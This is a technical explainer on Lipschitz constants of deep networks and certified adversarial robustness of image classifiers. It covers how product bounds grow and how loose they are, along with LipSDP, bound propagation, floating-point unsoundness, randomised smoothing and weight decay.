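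This describes the worst case, in which every step is as large as possible and points the same way. The upper bound of their two-layer network rose much more slowly. The analysis suggests shrinking the learning rate quickly enough to keep the total distance finite. *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints* (Sung, Kratsios and Forman, 2025) develops this approach. However, the divergence proof shows that a network whose constant stays bounded can't bring its cross-entropy loss to zero.

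The upper bound is a product over layers, so modest growth in each layer compounds into enormous growth in the bound. ResNet50's bound rises from 10²⁷ to 10⁴⁰ if the average factor per layer grows only from 3.5 to 6.3.

Much of the exponent is present before training begins. Luo, McDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization-Induced Dynamics of Lipschitz Continuity in Neural Networks*, calculate the product bound for random initial weights. Under Kaiming initialisation, the usual choice for ReLU networks, a large square weight matrix has a spectral norm of about 2√2, or 2.8. The product over fifty such layers is about 4 × 10²², within a few orders of magnitude of what Khromov and Singh found. Kaiming initialisation keeps typical activations at about the same size from layer to layer, but the spectral norm is the most that a weight matrix can stretch any vector, and a random matrix stretches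 some directions far more than a typical one.

Cross-entropy also accounts for little of the later growth. Because the layers' effects multiply, doubling every logit in a 50-layer network with the scaling property above takes only a 1.4% increase in each layer's weights, and it doubles the product bound. A rise of 13 orders of magnitude in the bound is far more than any plausible increase in the logits would require, so most of it must come from growth in the layers' norms that does not make the logits correspondingly larger.

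### A model of growth over time

Luo and colleagues track how the product bound changes at each step of training with SGD. They work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the logarithms of the layers' spectral norms. They model each weight matrix as moving partly along the average gradient and partly at random, since each batch gives a slightly different gradient. In this model, three terms determine how the bound changes.

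Drift raises a layer's spectral norm when the average update strengthens the direction that the layer already stretches most, and lowers it when the average update weakens that direction. The random part of the update in the same direction can push the norm either way.

The third term makes random fluctuations raise the norm on average. For example, a 2×2 matrix that leaves both coordinates unchanged has a spectral norm of 1. If noise raises the first coordinate's factor to 1.1, the norm rises to 1.1, but if noise lowers that factor to 0.9, the norm stays at 1 because the second coordinate still has a factor of 1. The two outcomes average 1.05. The effect is strongest when a layer's two largest singular values are close together, and larger batches weaken it by averaging out the noise.

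To test the model, Luo and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and recorded the gradients on individual examples. The bound they computed from these gradients closely followed the one they measured, including in runs with batch normalisation, dropout, weight decay or adversarial training. This shows that the three terms account correctly for the growth. However, the calculation can't forecast the growth, because it uses gradients that are available only after training.

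In the 1,766-epoch run on CIFAR-10, drift was the main influence. The upward push from noise was usually about a tenth as large, but it lasted to the end of training and accumulated. Luo and colleagues argue from this that the bound grows without limit near convergence, driven by noise after the drift has faded.

That conclusion is stronger than their argument supports. All three terms depend on gradients, which vanish on a perfectly fitted data set. If the gradient on each example shrinks as 1/t, as it does in the one-dimensional example, the noise term shrinks at least as fast as 1/t², and its total contribution over unlimited time is finite. The constant in that example still goes to infinity, but only because of drift. The long run is inconclusive because its training loss was still about 0.01 when it ended.

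The model also helps to explain why noisy labels can slow the bound's growth. Drift acts on the logarithm of the bound, so if pure noise in part of the training signal halves the drift, a bound that would have grown 100-fold grows only about 10-fold. This applies when the network can't memorise its wrong labels, so their effects mostly cancel out.

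## How much of a huge bound is real sensitivity, and how much is looseness?

Most of a bound like 10⁴⁰ is probably looseness. In networks small enough to measure the true Lipschitz constant almost exactly, the product bound overestimates it by a factor of about 2 at each junction between layers, and these factors multiply. Nobody can compute the true constant of a large network, but sampling suggests the same conclusion without proving it.

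### Stretched directions that do not line up

The product bound is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most feeds into the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, two outputs and the weight matrices

W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10),

where diag(a, b) multiplies the first coordinate by a and the second by b. Both matrices have a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. But W₂ shrinks the coordinate that W₁ stretched and stretches the one that W₁ shrank. Together they leave both coordinates as they were, and the ReLU between them can only set a coordinate to zero. The true constant is 1. In a stack of 25 such pairs, the product bound is 10⁵⁰ and the true constant is still 1.

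If we replace W₂ with diag(10, 0.1), both layers stretch the first coordinate tenfold. The norms are still both 10, but the true constant is now 100.

Than proves a general version of this for ReLU networks whose layers have spectral norms of at most s₁, …, s_K. For any a₁, …, a_K with each a_k between 0 and s_k, some network in this family has a Lipschitz constant of exactly a₁ · … · a_K. Choosing a_k = s_k gives a network that attains the product bound, so a smaller bound that is always valid has to use more information about the network than the norms alone.

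The theorem shows that such networks exist, but not that training produces them. Than stresses that uncountably many networks have exponentially large constants, but this doesn't make them common. A line across a square also has uncountably many points, yet a randomly chosen point of the square has zero probability of lying on it.

A network must be carefully constructed to attain the product. Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, built ReLU networks that attain it by matching each layer's most stretched direction to the next layer's. They made every component of the matched directions non-negative so that ReLU would leave them unchanged. They note that layers with random weights don't behave like this.

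### What misalignment saves

The method SeqLip, which Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, introduced, takes the directions into account. A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off when it is negative. At almost every input, the network's Jacobian is therefore

Wₙ Dₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ … D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. SeqLip treats each junction between two layers separately and assumes the on/off pattern that lets the most stretching through, whether or not any input produces it.

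Suppose that each layer stretches one direction far more than all others. Let the unit vector u be the direction of the first layer's most stretched output, and let the unit vector v be the direction that the next layer stretches most. The junction between the two layers then multiplies the product bound by the largest value of |Σ dᵢuᵢvᵢ| over all patterns of zeros and ones dᵢ. This factor is 1 if u and v are the same.

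If u and v are independent random directions in a wide layer, the factor is close to 1/π, or 0.32. The best pattern keeps the positive terms uᵢvᵢ and drops the negative ones. The positive terms make up about half of Σ|uᵢvᵢ|, which is close to 2/π. Without ReLU, the positive and negative terms would largely cancel, and the factor would typically be about 0.08 for a layer of 100 units.

A 50-layer network has 49 junctions between layers. Since π⁴⁹ is about 10²⁴, random directions would reduce the product bound by about 24 orders of magnitude. That is a large part of the 40-order gap measured for ResNet50, though the calculation ignores that network's shortcut connections.

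This case is idealised, because training can correlate the directions in neighbouring layers, and real layers usually stretch several directions by similar amounts. Scaman and Virmaux also give a formula for layers whose second singular value is not negligible. If that value is a tenth of the largest, the guaranteed factor per junction weakens from 0.32 to 0.54, and 49 junctions remove only 13 orders of magnitude from the bound. If it is half the largest, the formula guarantees no improvement.

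To measure the overshoot directly, they trained ReLU networks with 20 units per layer on synthetic data with only two input dimensions. A grid search over the inputs could then find the steepest point almost exactly:

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

Between 4 and 10 layers, the product bound grew almost 600-fold while the constant found by grid search grew 2.6-fold. At 10 layers the product bound was about 1,100 times too large, or a factor of 2.2 per junction, compared with 1.7 to 2.1 in the shallower networks. SeqLip lowered the 10-layer bound by a factor of only 8, whereas the ideal case would have given a factor of π⁹, or about 30,000.

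*Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compares upper bounds for ReLU networks that approximate x². The networks' structure makes their exact Lipschitz constants easy to calculate. Networks of different depths compute nearly the same function, but for one way of writing them, all but one of the bounds grow exponentially with depth, and the other grows linearly.

SeqLip reduced the bound for AlexNet from 3.6 × 10⁷ to 5.5 × 10⁶, but the smaller figure is not a proven bound because Scaman and Virmaux had to search heuristically for the best on/off patterns in wide layers. A search that misses the best pattern returns too small a number. Piat and colleagues ran a greedy version of SeqLip on their networks, whose Lipschitz constant they knew to be 1, and it rarely gave the correct value.

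### Why nobody computes the constant exactly

The Lipschitz constant is hard to compute exactly even for a network with one hidden layer and one output. Each hidden unit that is on adds a fixed vector to the gradient. The constant is the length of the longest sum these vectors can form, counting only sets of units that some input can switch on together. With 100 units there are about 10³⁰ sets to consider.

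Scaman and Virmaux prove that this problem is NP-hard by showing that any algorithm for it could also maximise a convex quadratic function over a cube, which is known to be hard. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the constant of every such network in time polynomial in the network's size. The survey by Luo and colleagues cites Jordan and Dimakis's result that even approximating the constant is intractable under the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. These results concern the hardest networks of each size, so a particular trained network may be easier, but a general method can't rely on that.

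### Tighter bounds from semidefinite programming

In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) proposed LipSDP, a method that gives a proven upper bound without searching through patterns. The product bound uses only the fact that a unit's output never changes by more than its input. LipSDP also uses the fact that a ReLU unit's output never falls when its input rises.

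The function f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), a case of an example in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), shows why this helps. When x changes by d, the two terms change by at most 3d and 2d. If they could change in opposite directions, f could change by 5d, but they can't, so f changes by at most 3d. The true constant is only 1 because both units are always on or off together, which neither bound takes into account.

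LipSDP applies this idea to all units at once. For two inputs x and z, let p be the difference in what a unit receives and q the difference in what it puts out. For ReLU, q(p − q) is never negative. LipSDP multiplies this expression by a non-negative weight for each unit and adds the results to get a total S. It then looks for the weights that give the smallest number ρ for which

‖f(x) − f(z)‖² + S ≤ ρ · ‖x − z‖²

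holds for all values of the differences that are consistent with the weight matrices. Since S is never negative, √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The inequality is equivalent to a certain matrix having no negative eigenvalues. Minimising ρ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a standard kind of convex optimisation problem.

LipSDP gives exactly 1 for the network with W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10) when it uses a separate weight for each unit. A version that needs less computation uses one weight for the whole layer and gives about 50, which is only about half the product bound of 100.

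Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version that couples pairs of units and needs more computation, but its bounds are not always valid. It assumes that q(p − q) is also non-negative when p is the difference between two units' input changes and q is the difference between their output changes. If one unit's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's from −1 to 0, both inputs rise by 1 but the outputs rise by 1 and 0, so p = 0, q = 1 and q(p − q) = −1. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) states the method without these couplings. It also shows that the product bound corresponds to one choice of the unit weights, so LipSDP, which finds the best choice, never gives a looser bound.

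It is less certain how close LipSDP's bounds are to the true Lipschitz constants. On networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, Fazlyab and colleagues found that the version with one weight per unit gave tighter bounds than SeqLip. They concluded that its bounds almost equalled the true constants after comparing them with the spectral norm of the matrix product Wₙ…W₁, which they took to be a lower bound.

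That assumption can fail. Kuang and colleagues give the example ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)), which is 0 for every x although its weights multiply to −10⁶. The comparison does show that LipSDP came close to the best bound obtainable using only the weights and the fact that ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1. Any such bound must allow for every unit being on at once.

Rescaling the hidden units gives some of LipSDP's advantage with less computation. Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, but it can change the product bound. In the worked example, this rescaling turns both matrices into the identity and lowers the product bound from 100 to 1.

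Kuang and colleagues tried this on a three-layer network of width 100 trained on MNIST. The product bound was 26.78. ECLipsE, a method that splits LipSDP into one small problem per layer, lowered it to 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Rescaling alone lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, more than half of ECLipsE's improvement. The product bound had little looseness to remove because the network had so few layers.

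Computation time limits LipSDP to fairly small networks. Fazlyab and colleagues needed about 12 minutes to bound a network with a single hidden layer of 3,000 units. A network with 50,000 units in 500 layers took about as long, but only because they split it into blocks of five layers and multiplied the blocks' bounds, which reintroduces the looseness of the product bound at the 99 junctions between blocks. The first layer of ResNet50 alone produces about 800,000 activations per image.

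In 2025, Syed and Hu still described scaling LipSDP to very large networks as an open question. They improved on ECLipsE-Fast, which replaces the semidefinite programs with an explicit formula that requires computing about one spectral norm per layer. Such formulas can be used on much larger networks, and their bounds usually fall between LipSDP's and the product bound.

### Biases and local bounds

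Even the best possible bound based only on the weights would be loose for many networks, because the true Lipschitz constant also depends on the biases. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1 and is flat elsewhere. Summing ten copies gives a network with a constant of 10. If we change the biases so that the ten rises don't overlap, the constant is 1. If we set all the biases to zero, each pair cancels and the constant is 0. All three networks have the same weights, so a bound that ignores the biases must be at least 10 for each of them, and the product bound is 20.

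Kuang and colleagues prove that this looseness can grow in proportion to a layer's width and compound across layers. LipSDP ignores the biases, so it too can be exponentially loose in deep networks.

Local methods use the biases by restricting the inputs to a region, usually a small ball around one image. They first bound the range of values that each unit can receive there. Units whose range is entirely positive are always on, those whose range is entirely negative are always off, and only the rest are uncertain. Fast-Lip, described by Luo and colleagues, bounds each entry of the gradient by assuming the worst case for the uncertain units. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) combines information about the region with small semidefinite programs, or with explicit formulas in its fastest version.

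Exact methods then resolve the uncertain units. LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis, represents each unit's state as a 0-or-1 variable and solves the resulting optimisation problem with an integer-programming solver. It computes exact constants when distance is measured by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest single change, but not by Euclidean length. Branch-and-bound methods split the problem into cases, such as one with a unit on and one with it off, bound the steepness in each, and discard any case that can't exceed the steepest point already found. Stopping early still leaves a valid upper bound.

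In the worst case, these exact methods take time exponential in the number of uncertain units. Khromov and Singh used simple bounds because, they said, tighter estimates would have restricted them to small data sets like MNIST, or CIFAR-10 at most.

The looseness of a local bound depends as much on the size of the region as on the size of the network. In a ball so small that no unit changes state, the network is linear and its local constant is the spectral norm of one Jacobian. As the ball grows, more units could be in either state, and the bounds on their ranges widen from layer to layer until the local bound is no better than a global one. A useful certificate needs a ball large enough to contain real changes to an image, so the exact constants that are easy to compute in tiny balls don't help.

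### How far to trust the sampled lower bound

For networks the size of ResNet50, the best evidence on the true Lipschitz constant comes from checking whether the network is much steeper at points outside the original sample than at points in it. Khromov and Singh did this for several networks, including the small one they trained on three overlapping clusters of points. That network's largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 at the million points spread across the square, while the product bound was 389.1. If the largest norm in the dense sample was close to the true maximum, the training points underestimated the constant by about 6%, and the product bound was 2.7 times too large.

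They also tested the pretrained ResNet18 on ImageNet. They took the 1,000 training images with the largest Jacobian norms and computed the norms at a million weighted averages of these images. These norms were typically larger than those at the training images, but by less than a factor of two.

However, testing averages of images is a fairly weak check, because it covers only the space between the images and doesn't involve searching for steep points. Scaman and Virmaux searched for them with simulated annealing, a randomised optimisation method, in convolutional networks trained on MNIST. In a 10-layer network, the search reached a norm of 107.8, compared with 38.3 from the data set.

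Even that search may have fallen well short of the maximum. In the 10-layer network with two-dimensional inputs, the same method found a norm of 5.8, while the data set gave 10.0 and the grid search found 17.1. So the sampled lower bound can be too small by a factor of two or three even in small networks. Errors of that size would explain almost none of a gap of 40 orders of magnitude, but nobody has shown that they stay this small in large networks.

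More samples don't solve the problem when inputs have many dimensions. On networks that Piat and colleagues built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, random sampling gave worse estimates as the input dimension grew. An ImageNet image has 150,528 pixel values. A steep region that spans half the range of each value fills only 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ of the input space, so a million random images would almost certainly all miss it.

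The CLEVER method is meant to correct for what sampling misses. It computes gradients at random points near an image and fits a statistical distribution to the largest ones to estimate the true maximum. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that this estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound, so it cannot certify a radius. An attacker searches for steep regions, including ones the random samples missed.

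## When does a large constant make a worst-case guarantee vacuous?

With pixel values between 0 and 1, a certificate for an ordinary image file is vacuous if its radius is smaller than one step of 1/255. The certified radius m/(√2 · L) falls below that step once L passes a threshold that depends on the margin. For a margin of 10, the threshold is about 1,800:

| L | Certified radius at margin 10 | Steps by which one pixel value can safely change |
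|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.0071 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.00071 | 0 |
| 10⁴⁰ | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0 |

A margin of 10 is large, since softmax gives the predicted class about 22,000 times the probability of its nearest rival. The certified radius grows only in proportion to the margin. With L = 10⁴⁰, certifying a radius of 0.5 would require a margin of 7 × 10³⁹, which is more than the usual 32-bit floating-point format can hold.

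### Radii smaller than rounding errors

Near a pixel value of 0.5, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, and neighbouring 64-bit ones about 10⁻¹⁶. A radius of 7 × 10⁻⁴⁰ is far smaller than either gap.

Certificates with radii this small may also be unsound. The proof applies to the network as a mathematical function, but a computer rounds the result of each operation. Rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are, so the program that runs has no Lipschitz constant.

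In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for certificates that rounding makes false. Murray used the formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which does its own calculations in exact arithmetic. For each of three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found pairs of inputs that the network classified differently, although the certifier had certified one input at a radius that covered the other. These radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit arithmetic they reached 0.009, which is more than two pixel steps.

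At commonly used radii, a search among ordinary test images found no false certificates for these three networks. Murray then added a bias of a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the handwritten-digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer, which leaves the Lipschitz constants unchanged but greatly magnifies the rounding errors. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. Murray's remedy is to calculate a separate bound on the rounding error and require the margin to exceed that as well.

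### The best a global constant can do

A better estimator could greatly reduce a bound like 10⁴⁰, but not below the true constant. For the ResNet18 that Khromov and Singh measured on ImageNet, that constant is at least about 279. With a margin of 10, the global formula therefore gives this network a radius of at most 10/(√2 × 279), or about 0.025.

That figure is in the units of the normalised inputs, and normalisation makes every change about 4.4 times larger. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, the constant is at least 1,240 and the radius at most 0.0057. That radius covers a change of one step (1/255) in at most two of the image's 150,528 values. Certifying a radius of 0.5 on the same scale would require a margin of nearly 900. So a global certificate for this network would be almost useless even if we could compute the constant exactly.

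Bounding the difference between two particular logits directly, or using a local bound, can get around this limit.

### Loose bounds and fragile networks

Suppose we want a guarantee at radius ε, but the certified radius is smaller. Let R be the distance from the image to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. If R is greater than ε, the network is robust at radius ε, but the bound is too loose to prove it. If R is less than ε, there is an adversarial example within ε of the image, so no sound method could give the guarantee.

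The margin and the Lipschitz constant cannot tell us which of these is true. Take the small ReLU network

f(x) = ReLU(1000x + 1) − ReLU(1000x − 1) − 1,

whose sign is the prediction. It outputs −1 when x is below −0.001 and 1 when x is above 0.001, and it rises with slope 1,000 in between. Its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1,000. At the input x = 1 the output is 1, so the certified radius is 1/1000, or 0.001. But the prediction changes only at x = 0, which is 1,000 times farther away.

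For g(x) = 1000x at x = 0.001, the output is again 1, the constant 1,000 and the certified radius 0.001, but this time there is a boundary at that distance. A vacuous certificate therefore doesn't show that a network is fragile, even when the constant is exact, because the network may be steep only far from the input. A local bound would distinguish these two cases, because f is flat within 0.999 of x = 1.

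Attacks can also help to distinguish a fragile network from a loose bound. A successful attack within ε proves that the network is fragile at that radius, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust, since a better one might succeed.

*SoK* (2020), a survey of certification methods, reports that effective attacks find adversarial examples for normally trained networks almost 100% of the time. It gives no single radius for this figure, but the radii in common use are small. *RobustBench* (2020) is a public benchmark that runs a standard set of attacks, AutoAttack, on image classifiers. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the main RobustBench settings are a Euclidean radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ radii of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. An ℓ∞ radius limits the change to each value in the image separately, so an attacker with a radius of 8/255 can change every value by up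 to about 3% of the full range.

If attacks succeed on nearly every image at such a radius, even a perfect verifier would certify almost none of them. Tighter bounds cannot give an ordinary network a useful guarantee at that radius, so the network itself has to change.

The looseness of the bound matters more at smaller radii. Tsuzuku and colleagues tested a small, ordinarily trained network, and a standard attack on it typically needed a change about 80 times the median certified radius. The true distance to the nearest adversarial example could lie anywhere between those two values.

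Looseness is also the likelier explanation for networks trained to resist attacks. *VanillaBench* counts 98 such networks in the RobustBench setting for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ radius 8/255, 20 in the Euclidean setting and 30 for ImageNet. These networks have no proofs of robustness, but each withstands AutoAttack on some share of the test images. That share is an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, since another attack might succeed on more images, and *RobustBench* invites outside researchers to look for one. If the attack results are roughly right, the product bound is vacuous for many images on which these networks are robust.

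### Following a range of inputs through the network

Bound propagation is an alternative to Lipschitz bounds for proving robustness. It starts from the set of all permitted changes to one image and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's value. If the predicted class's logit stays above every other logit throughout the final range, the prediction is certified. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, stores only a lowest and a highest value for each unit.

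To find the highest value a unit can receive, the method multiplies each positive weight by the highest value of the unit it comes from and each negative weight by the lowest, then adds the bias. To find the lowest value, it swaps the highest and lowest inputs. ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero. *SoK* reports that this requires four matrix-vector products per layer, so the calculation takes about as long as running the network a few times.

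Intervals are loose because they ignore how the units' values are related. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(x + 1), and the output is the first minus the second, which is always 0. If x can range from −0.5 to 0.5, each unit ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. Interval arithmetic allows one unit to be at its highest while the other is at its lowest, so it gives the output a range from −1 to 1.

This error compounds much as the product bound does. Half the width of a unit's range is the sum of the half-widths in the previous layer, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Taking absolute values removes all cancellation between positive and negative weights, and ReLU can narrow a range but never widen it. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) calculates that, for networks with random weights, no ReLU, two layers and 500 hidden units, the true output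 range is on average only about 5.6% as wide as the interval. This fraction shrinks exponentially with depth.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of some of the dependencies between units. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used version called CROWN, which encloses each ReLU unit between two straight lines. For a unit that is always on or always off, the two lines coincide and the enclosure is exact.

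The loss comes from units that could be either on or off. If a unit's input y ranges from −1 to 3, CROWN uses 0.75(y + 1) as the upper line, which joins the two ends of the ReLU graph over that range, and y as the lower line. At y = 0 the true output is 0, but the upper line allows 0.75. When the range extends farther below zero than above it, CROWN uses a flat lower line at zero instead, which leaves less area between the lines.

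CROWN then works backwards from the output. The gap between two logits is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To find a lower bound on this gap, the method replaces each unit with a positive weight by its lower line and each unit with a negative weight by its upper line. The result is a linear function of the previous layer, and repeating the substitution gives a linear function of the image, w·x + c. Over all images within a Euclidean distance ε of the original x₀, the lowest value of this function is

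w·x₀ + c − ε · ‖w‖.

If this is positive for every rival class, the prediction is certified at radius ε. The length of w has the same role as √2 · L in the Lipschitz formula, but it describes the network only near one image. Because w and c depend on ε, Zhang and colleagues find the largest certifiable radius by trying different values of ε.

This method gives the exact answer in the example with two identical units. Both units are always on, so the output is (x + 1) − (x + 1), which is 0.

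### Bound propagation on ordinary networks

Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on fully connected ReLU networks with 1,024 units per layer. They also tested Fast-Lip, which uses a local Lipschitz bound. The average certified radii were:

| Network | Fast-Lip, Euclidean | CROWN, Euclidean | CROWN, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.065 | 0.228 | 0.0100 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.0041 | 0.075 | 0.0017 |

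On the CIFAR-10 network, CROWN's Euclidean radius was 18 times larger than Fast-Lip's. If pixel values span a range of 1, as is usual, a radius of 0.075 covers a change of 19 steps of 1/255 in one value, or of one step in about 365 values. The Euclidean certificate is therefore small but not strictly vacuous. The average ℓ∞ radius is less than half a step, so it doesn't cover even a one-step change. It is one-eighteenth of the usual test radius of 8/255.

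These averages somewhat overstate how well the method performs. For each of 100 test images, Zhang and colleagues picked one wrong class at random and certified only that the prediction could not change to that class. A full certificate has to rule out every wrong class, including the closest one.

Better choices of line can improve the results only to a limited extent. *SoK* describes a proof by Salman and colleagues that no method of this kind can beat the linear program that encloses each uncertain unit in the smallest possible triangle. Solving that program for one image on a typical CIFAR-10 network takes several hours to several days, and the certified radius is still usually 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the true one.

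Exact verifiers close this remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. They decide whether an adversarial example exists within ε, so if a verifier finishes without certifying an input, the cause is a real adversarial example and not a loose bound. *SoK* reports that, for networks not trained for certification, exact verifiers can handle at most about 10,000 units and six layers, far too few for ResNet50.

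In the survey's experiments on larger networks, linear bounds usually did best, because exact methods were too slow and most others were so loose that they certified almost 0% of test images. Beyond about ten layers, linear bounds also fail to certify any useful radius, because the bounds get looser with each layer. Interval propagation runs easily on ImageNet networks but gives trivial bounds there.

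A method can certify 0% of test images solely because its bounds are too loose, even when the network is robust on some of them. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) compares three ways of bounding the same CIFAR-10 network, which was trained to have tight interval bounds. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, interval bounds certified about 30% of the test images as both correctly classified and robust. A form of linear propagation certified none of them with its usual choice of lines, which works better on ordinary networks, but about 30% with lines suited to the way this network was trained.

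*SoK* also found that networks trained for one kind of certificate often look fragile when tested with another. Lipschitz bounds are likewise usually trivial on ordinary networks but can be useful on networks trained to keep the bounds small. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) trained networks this way in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* and certified 78.1% of CIFAR-10 test images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255.

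### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing runs the network on many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and predicts the most common class. The certificate applies to this majority vote. It requires no analysis of the network's layers and does not depend on the original network's Lipschitz constant, so a product bound of 10⁴⁰ does not affect it.

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Let p be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the most common class. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that, if p is above 1/2, the majority vote cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

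r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

The formula comes from asking how badly a network with a given p could behave. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The most harmful arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to this movement, with the predicted class filling everything on the near side. For the cloud to have a share p on that side, the boundary must lie a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) ahead of its centre. After the move, the share is

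Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which falls to 1/2 when the centre reaches the boundary. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other arrangement lowers the share faster.

The same expression shows that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The radius is Φ⁻¹(p) divided by this bound. So smoothing also gives a Lipschitz certificate, but for a new function whose constant we bound in advance by choosing the noise. Multiplying all the original network's logits by 10¹⁵ doesn't change the certificate, because smoothing uses only the predicted class of each noisy copy.

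### What smoothing costs

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original network remains as easy to attack as before when used without noise. The network must also be able to recognise images under heavy noise. With σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, a typical noise vector has a length of about 194, while the certified radius is around 1. Developers therefore train the original network on noisy images, which usually lowers its accuracy on clean ones.

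More noise permits larger radii but hides more of the image. *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness* (2020) includes these results for smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10, giving the share of test images both correctly classified and certified at each radius:

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
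| 0.25 | 75% | 60% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 55% | 41% | 23% | 9% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 47% | 39% | 34% | 22% | 14% | 10% |

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it from samples. It puts a lower confidence bound on p into the formula and abstains if that bound is 1/2 or less. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), the original experiments used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate.

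The sudden zeros in the table come from sampling. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the confidence bound on p is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. For σ = 0.25, this limit is 0.95, so no image can reach a radius of 1.0.

Sampling is also slow. Hu and colleagues note that researchers typically test smoothing on only 1% of the ImageNet validation images. Even those 500 images, at 100,000 copies each, require 50 million runs of the network. Once the constant is known, a Lipschitz certificate needs one run per image, and its guarantee is not subject to sampling error.

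In return, smoothing gives useful radii on large networks. The leaderboard in *SoK*, which covers work published up to August 2022, lists smoothed ImageNet classifiers that certify 45% of test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.0 and 30.4% at 2.0. A radius of 1.0 is about 175 times the largest radius the global formula could give the ordinary ResNet18 at a margin of 10.

Smoothing does much worse against ℓ∞ changes to large images. If an attacker can change every value by up to ε, the change can have a Euclidean length of ε times the square root of the number of values. For an ImageNet image that root is 388, so covering an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 requires a Euclidean radius of 1.5. The best smoothed classifier on the leaderboard certified 38.2% of images at that radius. Covering RobustBench's 4/255 requires a Euclidean radius of 6.1. With 100,000 samples, σ must then be at least 1.6, so the noise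 added to a typical pixel value would be larger than the full range from black to white.

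## How far does weight decay hold the constant down?

Weight decay limits the Lipschitz constant, but in a deep network the limit is usually far too high for the product bound to be useful. At the common decay strength of 0.0001, the general guarantee allows a ten-layer classifier to have a product bound of 10¹⁸, even at the exact minimum of its training objective. Stronger decay lowers the limit quickly but also shrinks the margins, so certificates may not improve.

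The derivations here are for networks without normalisation layers, because a normalisation layer cancels changes in the scale of the weights before it.

### A finite minimum

In plain gradient descent, weight decay amounts to adding a penalty to the loss. Write ‖W‖_F for the Frobenius norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a network of n layers, training then minimises

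cross-entropy + (λ/2) · (‖W₁‖_F² + … + ‖Wₙ‖_F²),

where λ is the strength of the decay. The slope of the penalty with respect to any weight is λ times that weight, so a step with learning rate η shrinks the weight by the fraction ηλ, in addition to following the gradient of the loss.

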